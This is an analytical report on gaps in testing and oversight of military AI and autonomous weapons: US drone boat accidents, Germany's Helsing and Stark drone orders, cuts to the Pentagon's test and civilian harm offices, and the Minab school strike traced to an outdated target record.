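After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, two people told Reuters. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the pause. Toby Magsig, an L3Harris executive, said the company stood behind the safety of its product.

The pause is the clearest consequence for a supplier in either case. Anduril's software, by contrast, was due to run on some of the boats in the 23 June test, weeks after the failed launch that led to the sailors' warning. Someone may have corrected and vetted its configuration by then, as the sailors had asked, but there is no public record of it.

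The Navy's dismissal of Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, who ran the office that buys its drone boats, is poor evidence that it held anyone responsible for the accidents. The Navy cited a loss of confidence after the Naval Inspector General had substantiated a complaint against him, but Reuters does not say that the complaint concerned the boats' safety. Reuters also reported on 20 August that the Navy had announced the dismissal about two months earlier, which is before the July collision and may be before the capsizing as well.

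Four people told Reuters that by August, Smith's former office was under review because of a series of setbacks and might be restructured or closed. The accidents may have contributed, but senior officials already had other doubts. In April, the office had boasted on LinkedIn about a successful software demonstration. Colin Carroll, then chief of staff to Deputy Defense Secretary Steven Feinberg, replied that he had "a feeling that there are changes in this program's future" and suggested that the program duplicated other work. In July, Feinberg questioned whether some of the Navy's purchases were cost-effective.

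Purchasing continued during the review. In mid-August the same office began accepting proposals for larger drone vessels that could carry containers and conduct strikes. Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by its deadline that month, far fewer than planned.

### Were the tests doing their job?

Anduril generally responds to criticism by saying that tests are supposed to produce failures. When Reuters asked in November 2025 about failures that included crashes of its Altius drone, spokesperson Shannon Prior called them "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said failure was an intentional part of testing. A columnist in Semafor's *Anduril CEO* thought the company was doing very well if the worst criticism of it was that its products sometimes failed in testing.

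This is a good defence of the Army's network, at least for the first few weeks. Chiulli raised the alarm before the Army had issued the system widely, and by Garciga's account engineers fixed most of the faults within a month. Britain's Chinook, by contrast, went to its squadrons without the rewrite that the testers wanted. If a new programme never produced an alarming memo, most likely nobody was checking it closely enough.

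Tests are most useful when they find problems that designers could not easily have foreseen. The Army did not need a field exercise to discover that its network did not limit what users could open. According to dev.ua, this omission contradicted the Pentagon's "zero trust" principles, which require a network to keep checking users after they have logged in. Engineers may reasonably show that a prototype works before they secure it, provided that it holds only dummy data. Chiulli wrote that users could potentially reach and misuse classified information, which suggests that this prototype held more than dummy data.

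The same objection applies more strongly to the boats. A button that blocks accidental commands is a basic precaution when people are towing the vessels, and the programme added it only after a man had ended up in the water. Anduril's defence also does not address the sailors' complaints about repeated safety violations and the company's guidance, neither of which a high rate of intentional test failures would explain.

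There is certainly evidence that the military was in a hurry. Chiulli wrote of a rush, Replicator had a fixed deadline, and a Pentagon procurement memo quoted by Hastings (2026) in *Discussion on Hegseth memo* called speed "our organizing principle". Haste alone does not prove that the military bought systems faster than it checked them, because a fast programme can also fix problems quickly. This probably did happen with the boats, since their basic safeguards came so late, but the public evidence cannot settle whether it happened with the network.

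The Army could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing a list of Chiulli's findings that shows when engineers fixed each one, who tested the fix, and whether it was a repair or a workaround. The list would not need enough detail about any vulnerability to help an attacker. If the access controls were working by 15 September 2025, the memo achieved its purpose, but if the Army ran the exercise without them, it put the schedule ahead of fixing them. It would also help to know whether Chiulli's office rated the system again before the June 2026 award, and what rating it gave.

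A direct test would be better still. A team independent of the programme office could use an ordinary soldier's login to try to open files the soldier is not authorised to see, and then see whether anyone noticed. For the boats, the equivalent evidence is any record of changes to Anduril's configuration between the sailors' report and the June test, including who approved them.

A finding that delayed a date or a contract would be just as telling. The pause in L3Harris's contract may be an example, if the accidents caused it. The Army has given no comparable example for its network.

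## Germany's purchase of AI-guided attack drones

On 25 February 2026, the budget committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, approved orders worth about €540 million for attack drones from two start-ups, Helsing of Munich and Stark of Berlin. Four months before the vote, Stark's drone had reportedly missed every target in trials with the British and German armies. Three months before the vote, a defence ministry unit had written up serious problems with Helsing's drone at the front in Ukraine. Both warnings became public through leaks or anonymous sources, and both came before the main order, when turning a system down costs least.

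### What the drones do on their own

Both drones are loitering munitions, which circle over an area, search for a target and dive into it with a warhead once an operator authorises the strike. Helsing's HX-2 weighs 12 kilograms and takes off from a catapult, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. Stark's Virtus takes off vertically, flies more than 130 kilometres and stays airborne for up to 90 minutes, according to Stark (2026).

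Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone* describes three automated functions in the HX-2. The drone navigates without satellite signals by matching the ground below against stored maps. It tracks a chosen target during the final approach, so it can still hit the target if jamming cuts the radio link. Its third function is recognising targets with AI. The Virtus is also meant to identify targets, according to the news agency report *Successful test of German drone weapon “Virtus”* (2025).

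These functions can fail in different ways. A navigation error sends the drone to the wrong place, and a tracking error makes it miss its target, perhaps after the operator has lost the link. A recognition error could lead the operator to approve a strike on the wrong object, which the drone might then hit accurately.

### Four misses

In April 2025 the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, announced two contracts for "a large number" of loitering munitions for troops to test. Commanders would then decide from the results whether to buy more, add suppliers or consider other systems, Janes reported.

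Stark brought four Virtus drones to Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya, and launched two. Both missed "considerably", according to a person quoted in Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*. Insiders told the newspaper Handelsblatt that the company left the range early because the tests had gone badly, according to The Jerusalem Post. Two more attempts failed in a German trial at Munster, where one drone missed by more than 150 metres and crashed into woodland, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. The Financial Times's source called the trial "a disaster for Stark". Helsing did far better in the German trials that October. All 17 of its HX-2 flights succeeded, although a successful flight is not necessarily a hit.

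Stark replied that setbacks were an integral part of developing new technology, much as Anduril had said of its failures in American tests. A source quoted in Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* added that the company was still adapting the drone to German and British needs. This is a fair defence of a failed trial, but a larger order needed better results. In January 2026, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that both drones had since "performed well" (DroneXL, 2026), but they gave no figures for the Virtus.

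### Reports from the front

Helsing had agreed in 2024 to supply Ukraine with 4,000 drones, first the older HF-1 model and later the HX-2. A ministry presentation dated 20 November 2025 described the progress of this supply. The unit that compiled it reported to General Gunter Schneider, head of the ministry's armed forces department, according to European Pravda's *Media* (2026).

Bloomberg saw the presentation. According to Kyiv Post's summary of Bloomberg's account, only 25 per cent of the HX-2s managed to launch in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, and both models lacked the AI components they were supposed to have for mid-flight guidance, final-approach guidance and visual target acquisition.

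In a second leak, Politico saw internal ministry information showing that the HX-2 had reached its target in five of 14 deployments in Ukraine. The article, reproduced in ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), attributes most of the failures to technical problems such as unstable video rather than to Russian countermeasures. According to Militarnyi's *WELT*, the newspaper Welt traced the same figures to a Ukrainian document given to the ministry, so the Politico and Welt reports probably rest on the same data.

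The public knows these documents only through press reports. Helsing said it was unaware of the presentation and rejected the claim that many drones had failed to take off. The company called the document unverified in The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*. Helsing told Politico that too few HX-2s had flown at the front to establish a reliable hit rate, and that the drone's hit rate was "close to or at 100 percent" in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

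If the AI components were missing, the front-line results are weak evidence about the AI that Germany was buying. Without guidance in the final approach, a pilot has to steer by video until impact, and unstable video was one of the reported causes of failure. This explanation would be worse for the supplier, which would have delivered drones without functions they were meant to have.

The German drones also differ from Ukraine's because the Bundeswehr set its own specifications. MOPO's *„Wichtiger Schritt“: Bundeswehr bekommt Kamikazedrohnen* points out that they therefore no longer count as combat-proven. Neither Helsing nor its critics could simply assume that the drones' wartime record, including the failures, applied to the German version.

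### What a few shots can show

If the Virtus hits its target half the time, the chance of four misses in a row is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 6.25 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, statisticians reject a hit rate only if it would produce such a poor result less than 5 per cent of the time. Four misses therefore do not rule out a true hit rate of 50 per cent, or any rate up to about 53 per cent.

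The same four misses are strong evidence against a very high hit rate. A drone that hits nine times in ten would miss all four attempts only once in 10,000 such sets. This assumes the attempts were independent, but a single fault could have caused all four misses. If engineers then fixed that fault, the old result would be a poor guide to how the new version performs.

A later test gives a useful comparison. In a US Army exercise in Lithuania, 17 HX-2s made 15 successful engagements and had two near-misses, according to a June 2026 Axios report relayed by UNITED24 Media. The same kind of calculation gives these ranges:

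| Test | Reported result | True success rates still compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtus, Kenya and Germany, 2025 | 0 hits in 4 attempts | 0 to 53% |
| HX-2, German trials, October 2025 | 17 successful flights in 17 | 84 to 100% |
| HX-2, Ukrainian front | 5 hits in 14 deployments | 13 to 65% |
| HX-2, US exercise in Lithuania, 2026 | 15 successes in 17 | 64 to 99% |

Helsing is right that 14 deployments are too few to establish a hit rate, but they do make a rate near 100 per cent very unlikely for those drones in those conditions. The ranges for Ukraine and Lithuania barely overlap, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The drones may have improved, conditions at the front may have been much harder than in the exercise, or the two armies may have counted differently, for example if one left out drones that never took off.

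Good evidence of the drones' accuracy would not cost much. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a drone hits at least 90 per cent of the time, testers would need 29 hits in a row. Helsing's first order was for 4,350 drones, with simulators and other equipment, at €267.7 million, or about €61,500 per drone. At that price, 29 drones would cost less than 1 per cent of the order. Testing in bad weather, under jamming and against moving targets would take more shots, but the total cost would still be small compared with the order.

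### What the ministry knew

The 14th Regiment's warning reached Berlin, since a ministry unit had put it in writing by 20 November 2025. It is less clear who read it. A ministry spokeswoman told Bloomberg that management had not reviewed or approved the presentation, which does not mean its contents were wrong.

Within three weeks, Germany's highest-ranking officer, General Carsten Breuer, publicly rejected claims of poor performance. He cited a hit probability of more than 90 per cent in recent tests, according to Kohanets and Frolova's *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. Both accounts could be right, because Breuer was describing German tests and the presentation concerned drones at the front, but his figure alone gave an incomplete picture.

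The ministry declined to comment to Politico on the five hits in 14. Two officials familiar with the purchase said the ministry was taking the Ukrainian data into account. On the day of the vote, the ministry said both companies had demonstrated the "required maturity and quality" in tests.

### The budget committee's conditions

German defence contracts worth more than €25 million need the budget committee's approval. The finance ministry submits each one, and the defence committee also considers it, as an agenda from the Bundestag (2026) shows. The defence ministry (BMVg) sent parliament a record of more than 100 such proposals in 2025, according to its review of the year. That is about two a week, so members can hardly investigate each weapon themselves.

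Normally the committee's consent covers a contract's whole value, including later orders, as ZDFheute's *Haushaltsausschuss billigt Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr* explains. The ministry wanted room to spend up to €4.3 billion on these drones, according to taz's *Stark und Helsing erhalten Zuschlag*; other reports put it at €4.4 billion. The governing parties approved the first orders, of roughly €270 million per company, but attached a resolution with conditions. The news agency AFP saw the text, which Kurier's *Deutsche Bundeswehr bekommt "Kamikaze-Drohnen"* quotes:

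- Purchases may not exceed €1 billion from each company.
- Every order after the first fixed one needs the committee's explicit consent.
- The ministry may place the planned follow-on orders only with proof that the drone has completed qualification, the official testing for service, and is ready for series production.
- To go above the cap, the ministry must submit a new case with an updated statement of need, a market analysis, a price check and proof of performance.
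- The ministry must report on progress, for the first time after six months.

The contracts themselves also allow the ministry to withdraw if a drone fails to qualify.

These conditions dealt with performance more directly than much of the public argument did. The Left party's defence spokesman, Ulrich Thoden, doubted that the companies had completed the necessary tests. But he and the Greens also objected to Peter Thiel, an American billionaire with a stake in Stark, who got much of the attention. The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, answered that Thiel held less than 10 per cent and had no access to operational matters.

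Pistorius also urged caution because, he said, drones dominate the war in Ukraine but nobody knows whether they still will in five years. Even if the drones work well, a cap limits the loss if they become outdated.

### Test results since the vote

In November 2026 the Bundeswehr's procurement office announced that both drones had passed live-fire tests, which its statement, *Loitering Munition* (2026), dates to the week of 9 November. hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026) reports that the Virtus finished its live-fire campaign in late August and only the HX-2 finished in November.

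Höller (2026) points out in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that the office did not disclose how many shots it fired or how many hit. The office had earlier let Breuer's figure of more than 90 per cent circulate, so secrecy alone does not explain the omission very well. The tests covered the approach to a designated target and the effect of the warhead. They were a good check on whether the drones now hit what an operator chooses, but a much weaker one on whether the software can tell a tank from a tractor.

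Neither drone had completed qualification by then. The office planned for the first drones to arrive before the end of 2026 for training, and the German armoured brigade in Lithuania is due to receive them from 2027.

The first progress report to the committee was due in late August 2026. The procurement office's statement does not mention that report or any comment by the Federal Court of Audit, Germany's national auditor, on the purchase.

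### Could the ministry still stop?

On paper, the ministry could end the contracts if defined criteria are met, and with two suppliers it could drop one and keep the other. It added a third supplier on 22 April 2026, when it signed a framework contract with Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms company (Fiorenza, *Bundeswehr orders FV-014 loitering munition from Rheinmetall*, 2026). The Bundestag's budget committee also showed it was willing to delay a purchase in April, when it paused an order for tank containers worth about €263 million after the price had more than doubled, although the brigade in Lithuania needed them (Großwald, *Bundestag Budget Committee Pauses EUR 262.67 Million Tankcontainer Procurement*, 2026).

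The committee can easily spot a doubled price in a submission, but it needs test results to stop a drone that misses too often, and those come from the ministry that wants to buy it. The public does not know what hit rate the drone must achieve to pass, or in what conditions.

The timetable also makes the purchase harder to stop. Breuer wants the drones ready for use in Lithuania in 2027, and the ministry said the first orders would supply enough for the brigade there. The committee's strictest controls therefore begin after the order that matters most for meeting the deadline. By then the ministry will have paid Helsing 15 per cent in advance, or about €40 million, and soldiers will have begun training. Development, testing and preparation for use deliberately overlap. This saves time if the drones work, but a late failure would disrupt preparation for use as well as testing.

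Approving the purchase in stages let the ministry and the committee avoid spending billions more on a poor drone, but the first several thousand drones would be harder to refuse. The ministry could still reject them if they failed qualification, but a brigade on NATO's eastern border would then not get its new weapon on time. Rheinmetall's case suggests that the ministry is reluctant to accept such a delay. Bloomberg's sources said in January that the company had failed to present a working demonstrator. Three months later it had a contract with a first order of €300 million, although its drone had not yet passed qualification.

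## Cuts to the Pentagon's own checking offices

The Bundestag depends on the German defence ministry for test results. The US Congress tried to avoid that problem in 1983, when it created a Pentagon office to oversee operational testing and report to lawmakers every year. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its staff by half. During the same year the Pentagon lost most of the people who worked on preventing and tracking harm to civilians. Its inspector general went on working and examined both the civilian harm programme and the department's use of AI, but the report on Maven is secret. (Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War, a name that appears on some of its reports.)

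### What the test office is for

The armed services run operational tests of their own systems. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) keeps a list of programmes to oversee and says its duty is to assess whether their testing is adequate. It says it approved 65 test plans and published 47 reports in the year before the cuts. It also reviewed 25 broader test strategies and master plans, and rejected one.

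A failed test can delay a programme and raise its costs. The model that mistook fuel lorries for missile launchers after the first snow could still do well if its programme office tested it in good faith in July, on clear footage and with experienced analysts. A reviewer with no stake in the delivery date is more likely to ask how the model performs in winter. But independent testing does not ensure that anyone acts on the results, as the Army's handling of the Patriot's classification fault showed.

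### The order of May 2025

In a memo of 27 May, Hegseth told the office to drop every function that was redundant or not required by law. The office had 94 staff (82 civilians and 12 military), and the cuts would leave it with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times (2025). He also ended contractor support within seven days, though managers could ask to keep the contractors they needed (The Washington Times, 2025).

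The memo put the savings at more than $300 million a year. Cutting about 50 posts cannot explain that, since each post would have to cost some $6 million a year. Most of the savings must come from elsewhere, presumably the contractors. If so, the office lost much more expertise than it would have from the staff cuts alone.

Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good systems to troops (Breaking Defense, 2025). The complaint has some basis, since a supplier, a development team and an armed service may all test the same software while troops wait for it. But the test office mostly judges other people's tests instead of repeating them, so shrinking it removes more second opinions than duplicate tests.

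Two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, challenged Hegseth over the cuts that October, calling them "dangerous". According to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025), they said the cuts put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, and they saw no evidence that the department had assessed the effects. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than the cuts save and will endanger troops. That prediction may take years to check, because many of the faults a smaller office misses will appear only once the weapons are in service.

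### What the smaller office reports about AI

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is the first since the cuts. In it, Carroll Quade, the Navy testing official whom Hegseth put in charge, writes that the office has maintained its objectivity and independence. The office still publishes unfavourable findings. FlightGlobal quotes the report's finding that a new Navy jamming pod is "currently not suitable for supporting operational missions", mainly because of reliability problems, and notes that a Navy missile succeeded in only one of three tests. However, the report covers October 2024 to September 2025, and nearly eight of those twelve months came before Hegseth's order. The next annual report will be a better guide to what the smaller office can do.

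In his introduction, Quade treats AI mainly as something testers are not yet equipped to handle. He calls for "significant and sustained investments" in test facilities, partly to imitate enemies who use AI. He wants programmes to build diagnostics into their software, and testers to measure how overloaded, tired or frustrated operators become. He also plans to use data from real operations, but the office now has half as many people to read it.

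Quade also wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. Combined tests can reveal a fault while it is still cheap to repair, but testers who help shape a programme from the start may find it harder to tell Congress that it has failed.

The report has chapters on ten department-wide programmes, including the F-35 fighter and a health records system, but Maven is not among them. Every combatant command (a headquarters that runs US operations in a region or field) now uses Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Army chapters include one on its Command Post Computing Environment but none on NGC2, which was still a prototype. The office may discuss either system elsewhere or in classified work, so a missing chapter does not prove that nobody tested it.

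Kane and Chaudhry write that the office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list since the cuts and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose AI models that change every few months. They appear to be the only source for the figure. They do not name the programmes, so it is unclear how many involved AI or had already finished their important tests.

Kane and Chaudhry see no other office ready to take over. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office began to develop clearer testing procedures in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to in-person work. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee for AI, but the department had missed the deadlines for all three by August 2026. A January 2026 strategy required it to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release and set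 up a board that can waive testing rules not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry do not oppose faster adoption and think many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon removed the barriers without building the capacity to test the systems it adopted.

### The staff who tracked harm to civilians

Civilian harm mitigation refers to the staff and procedures for foreseeing, reducing and investigating harm to civilians from military operations. These staff matter for AI because a strike on a misidentified target can look like a success to the unit that carried it out. The mistake may go unnoticed unless someone collects reports from the ground, works out who died and traces the error to its source.

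The Biden administration built up this work after a misidentification led an American drone strike to kill 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. A year later the Pentagon published a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions. It also drew on nine studies published between 2013 and 2022, so the Kabul strike was not its only cause. One objective was to reduce target misidentification and the mental biases that contribute to it. Congress also required the department by law to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises the commands.

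As well as guarding against mistakes, the centre built a layer of civilian information for the map in Maven and an AI assistant that helps staff analyse such information, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). In an Army exercise, the assistant cut the time needed to validate the information by 97 per cent. Three Army corps asked for access to improved versions. The 97 per cent figure is the department's own and measures speed, so it does not show how often the assistant was right.

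In early 2025, Hegseth asked the top commanders about cutting the civilian harm programme, expecting them to agree, but all opposed the cuts, according to ProPublica (2026). That February, the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the centre. In May, the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre.

Hegseth had still not announced a decision on the February proposals by April 2026, but officials scaled back the work without one. The committee in charge of the plan stopped meeting after December 2024. The Army stopped funding a database of civilian harm. One command had lost most of its civilian harm staff by March 2025, and an official at another did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. Cuts made this way are hard to challenge because nobody has to sign a decision or give reasons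 for it.

| Staff | Before | After | Reduction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | About 40 | 9 | 78% | Department of War |
| Central Command's civilian harm team | 10 | 1 | 90% | Los Angeles Times |
| Several civilian harm teams together | Not given | Fewer than 20 | Roughly 90% | Los Angeles Times |

The department describes the centre's loss as "approximately two thirds", but by its own figures the loss was more than three quarters. The other numbers come from anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the cuts. Central Command runs US operations in the Middle East, including the 2026 war against Iran, and no civilian harm team reviewed the school at Minab before American missiles hit it.

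### "May not comply"

On 13 May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) reported on the plan. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed six or seven of the 11 objectives (the report's text and appendix differ) and partly completed the others. By the end of September 2025 it had fully completed none, and work had stalled or gone backwards. As a result, the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires. Officials from the commands and the Joint Staff, which serves the country's top military officers, warned that the cuts increased the risk of civilian deaths and failed strikes.

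Some of the shortcomings had causes other than the cuts. At least 14 parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. The committee in charge took until December 2024 to say which offices were responsible for which actions, and even then it was often vague. The database was due to enter use in October 2025, but users who tried it found it unusable, and the Army later stopped the project.

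Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, had argued in December 2025 that the department obeyed the law because it had appointed a senior official for civilian casualty policy and the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance, and thought the centre and the policy should reflect the current leaders' priorities. The inspector general replied that the law gives both the official and the centre specific tasks, and that Colby had not explained how they would carry them out. The inspector general's argument is stronger. A staff of nine is enough to keep the centre in existence, but the law lists nine purposes for it, and three of them were to depend on the abandoned database.

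The Joint Staff also claimed that the department was complying and asked the inspector general to delete several criticisms. But in the same comments it asked him to attribute the warning about civilian deaths and failed strikes to the Joint Staff, so it evidently did not dispute the danger.

The process was slow. The inspector general's team showed the Joint Staff its preliminary findings in July 2025 and sent out a draft report in September. The final report came ten months after the preliminary findings and about ten weeks after the war against Iran began. Officials had still not agreed to carry out either of its recommendations, so the inspector general classed both as "unresolved".

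Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, went further than the inspector general, who had said only that the department might not be complying with its policy. Smith told Army leaders, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

Wes Bryant, the centre's former chief of civilian harm assessments, lost his job after blowing the whistle on efforts to dismantle the programme. In The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026), he calls the report a whitewash. He says it ignores that officials targeted the whole programme for immediate shutdown and removed 90 per cent of its posts. In his view, the centre has been "a shell on paper" since March 2025, with no budget, no real mission and no view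 of investigations and operations.

Bryant is partly right. The report describes the proposals to eliminate the centre, but it gives no total for the lost staff, and much of it is about missed deadlines and unclear guidance. He probably overstates the centre's inactivity. In June 2025 it taught a week-long course for people who assess civilian harm, and in August it began a study of that spring's American air campaign in Yemen. His more serious charge is that the centre's staff can no longer see what is happening in current operations, and neither activity disproves it.

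The day after the report's date, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, about press reports that strikes in Iran had hit 22 schools and multiple hospitals. "There's no way we can corroborate that," he answered, according to The Intercept. A working database would have kept such press reports in one place, though investigators would still have had to check them.

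### The inspector general's evaluations of AI

The inspector general's work on AI began before the cuts. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) examined the office that leads the department's AI policy. The evaluators had also planned to examine how the office acquired and developed AI products, but they found so much basic policy unfinished that they limited the evaluation to policy. They said they would consider evaluating the products later.

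A directive defining the AI office's role was due by June 2022 and was still a draft two years later. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to four organisations that had merged to form the office. The AI office also disagreed with the department's chief information officer about what "digital infrastructure" included, and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped.

The AI office neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations, but it finished one overdue document before the evaluation came out in November 2024 and later published the directive, according to Federal News Network. In August 2025 the department made the AI office report to the under secretary for research and engineering. The stated purpose, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), was to "drive AI adoption". The official responsible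 for the office's unfinished policy work must therefore also get AI into use faster.

### What a classified report reveals

In September 2024 the DoD Inspector General announced a joint evaluation of Maven with the watchdog of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images. The DoD Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (2024) gives the aim as assessing how effectively the agency had built Maven into its work and supplied the technology to the rest of the department. The evaluators finished on 10 February 2026, 18 days before the war against Iran began. Their report is classified, and the DoD Inspector General offers no redacted version.

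The DoD Inspector General's public record shows that the report makes one recommendation, which is still open. The text of the recommendation is also classified. It could concern the accuracy of Maven's identifications, but it could equally concern training, contracts or record-keeping, and it could ask for anything from a minor change to a complete overhaul. The record does not label it "significant", but it doesn't give that label to the recommendations in another classified evaluation by the Inspector General either, so outsiders may learn very little from the label.

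"Open" is also ambiguous. The inspector general uses it both for recommendations that officials have rejected and for those they have accepted but not finished carrying out. Secrecy does not mean that the findings were bad, because even a favourable report might have to describe how the agency finds targets. The inspector general's office started the evaluation on its own initiative, according to a spokesperson cited in DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA's Maven integration*, so the evaluation does not show that anyone had complained.

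The evaluation may also have left out much of what soldiers now call Maven. It covered one agency's use of a programme that began with image recognition, whereas Palantir's Maven Smart System does much more. Outsiders can reasonably conclude that a watchdog examined an important part of Maven before the war and wanted something changed, but not that it warned of a particular danger or found the system safe.

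On 29 June 2026 the inspector general began to check whether officials had acted on earlier recommendations. The DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) covers the Maven report, the 2024 evaluation of AI policy, a classified report from August 2023 on language technology, and two reports on quantum technology. Some recommendations had been open for almost three years. The Maven recommendation was less than five months old, so the agency may have needed more time. The evaluators do not plan to measure how accurately Maven identifies objects.

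## The Minab school strike and the warning that did not reach the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base. The IRGC is Iran's most powerful military force. American target records still listed the site as military. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes there about seven years earlier, but had recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the main target database.

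The analyst's remark was about a building, not a software fault. The matter became a military AI problem when the uncorrected record went into Maven, and some Maven users reportedly assumed that the system would alert them to old information. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials. The Pentagon had still not released its own investigation in mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

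### The morning of the strike

*Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Bo, 2026) reports that the school was in session that Saturday, with about 260 pupils present. When the bombing began, staff telephoned parents to come for their children. Abdollah Karyanipak, who lost two sons aged seven and eight, was waiting outside the front door when the first missile hit. He says he arrived at about 11:20, but the provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* includes both accounts and a satellite image from about 10:30 in which the buildings are undamaged.

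Officials in the American investigation say two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. Karyanipak heard three or four large explosions, and a video shows at least four plumes of smoke, so other missiles were probably hitting the base next door. By 11 March the US military had preliminarily found that an American "targeting error" caused the deaths, according to Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*.

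Estimates of the death toll range from just over 150 to nearly 200. In the first days Iranian state media gave at least 175, and a panel of UN experts cited reports of more than 160 children killed, according to Global News. Middle East Eye reported that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman spoke of 168 "little angels". Both early figures for children were probably too high. In April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final total of 156 deaths. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child.

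The prosecutor works for a government at war with the United States, but the prosecutor's total is lower than the one the government's own media had given, and it is the only one with a full breakdown. The breakdown shows that 73 of the 120 pupils were boys, although the school is commonly described as a girls' school. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) says that the news outlet Drop Site, which interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, gave the same figures for the dead, children and teachers in October. Drop Site may have taken those figures from the prosecutor. Bloomberg put the total at nearly 200 in June and at more than 150, including at least 123 children, in September.

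### From naval base to school

Satellite images showed that the building's use had changed. The Washington Post's analysis found that a wall went up between the school and the base in 2015 and that separate entrances were added by early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for games. In 2022 further walls went up around what is now a medical clinic. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings that Reuters searched after the strike.

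Accounts differ on what the US military thought the building was. One person told The Washington Post that the military had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. A second person knew of an arms depot in the same area but could not say whether the missiles had hit the wrong building or the intended building had been misidentified. Later accounts call it a naval or IRGC facility. These descriptions may be compatible if the military's record classed the whole compound as a naval base and this building as a factory inside it, but nobody has published the record.

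Old images are only part of the explanation. The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old images that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Images that old would date from about 2019, when the walls, entrances and pitch were already there. Either the officials' images were older or less detailed than the commercial ones, or they showed signs of a school and nobody was looking for them.

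### The analyst's remark

In 2019, an analyst examining possible future targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the remark never reached military commanders. Others reviewed the same building several times over the following years, and none of them updated the target database. This account comes from the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on people familiar with the investigation. Only one of those people gave 2019 as the year of the remark.

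The remark came from someone in a position to know, and anyone with a recent photograph could have checked it. Its wording is not public, so it is unclear whether it was specific enough to count as a credible warning. Bloomberg's sources describe remarks about "changes at the site". The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst noticed the building appeared to be a school and told one other person. A note that read "new wall and entrance on the east side" would have given readers much less reason to act than one that read "this is now a school".

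FEMA officials had told their supplier about a faulty model but documented nothing. The analyst in 2019 did write the problem down, but in a place where the people who could act on it would not see it. At least two of the systems analysts use to comment on imagery have historically not been connected to the official target database, and people familiar with the systems told Bloomberg that the resulting coordination problem continues.

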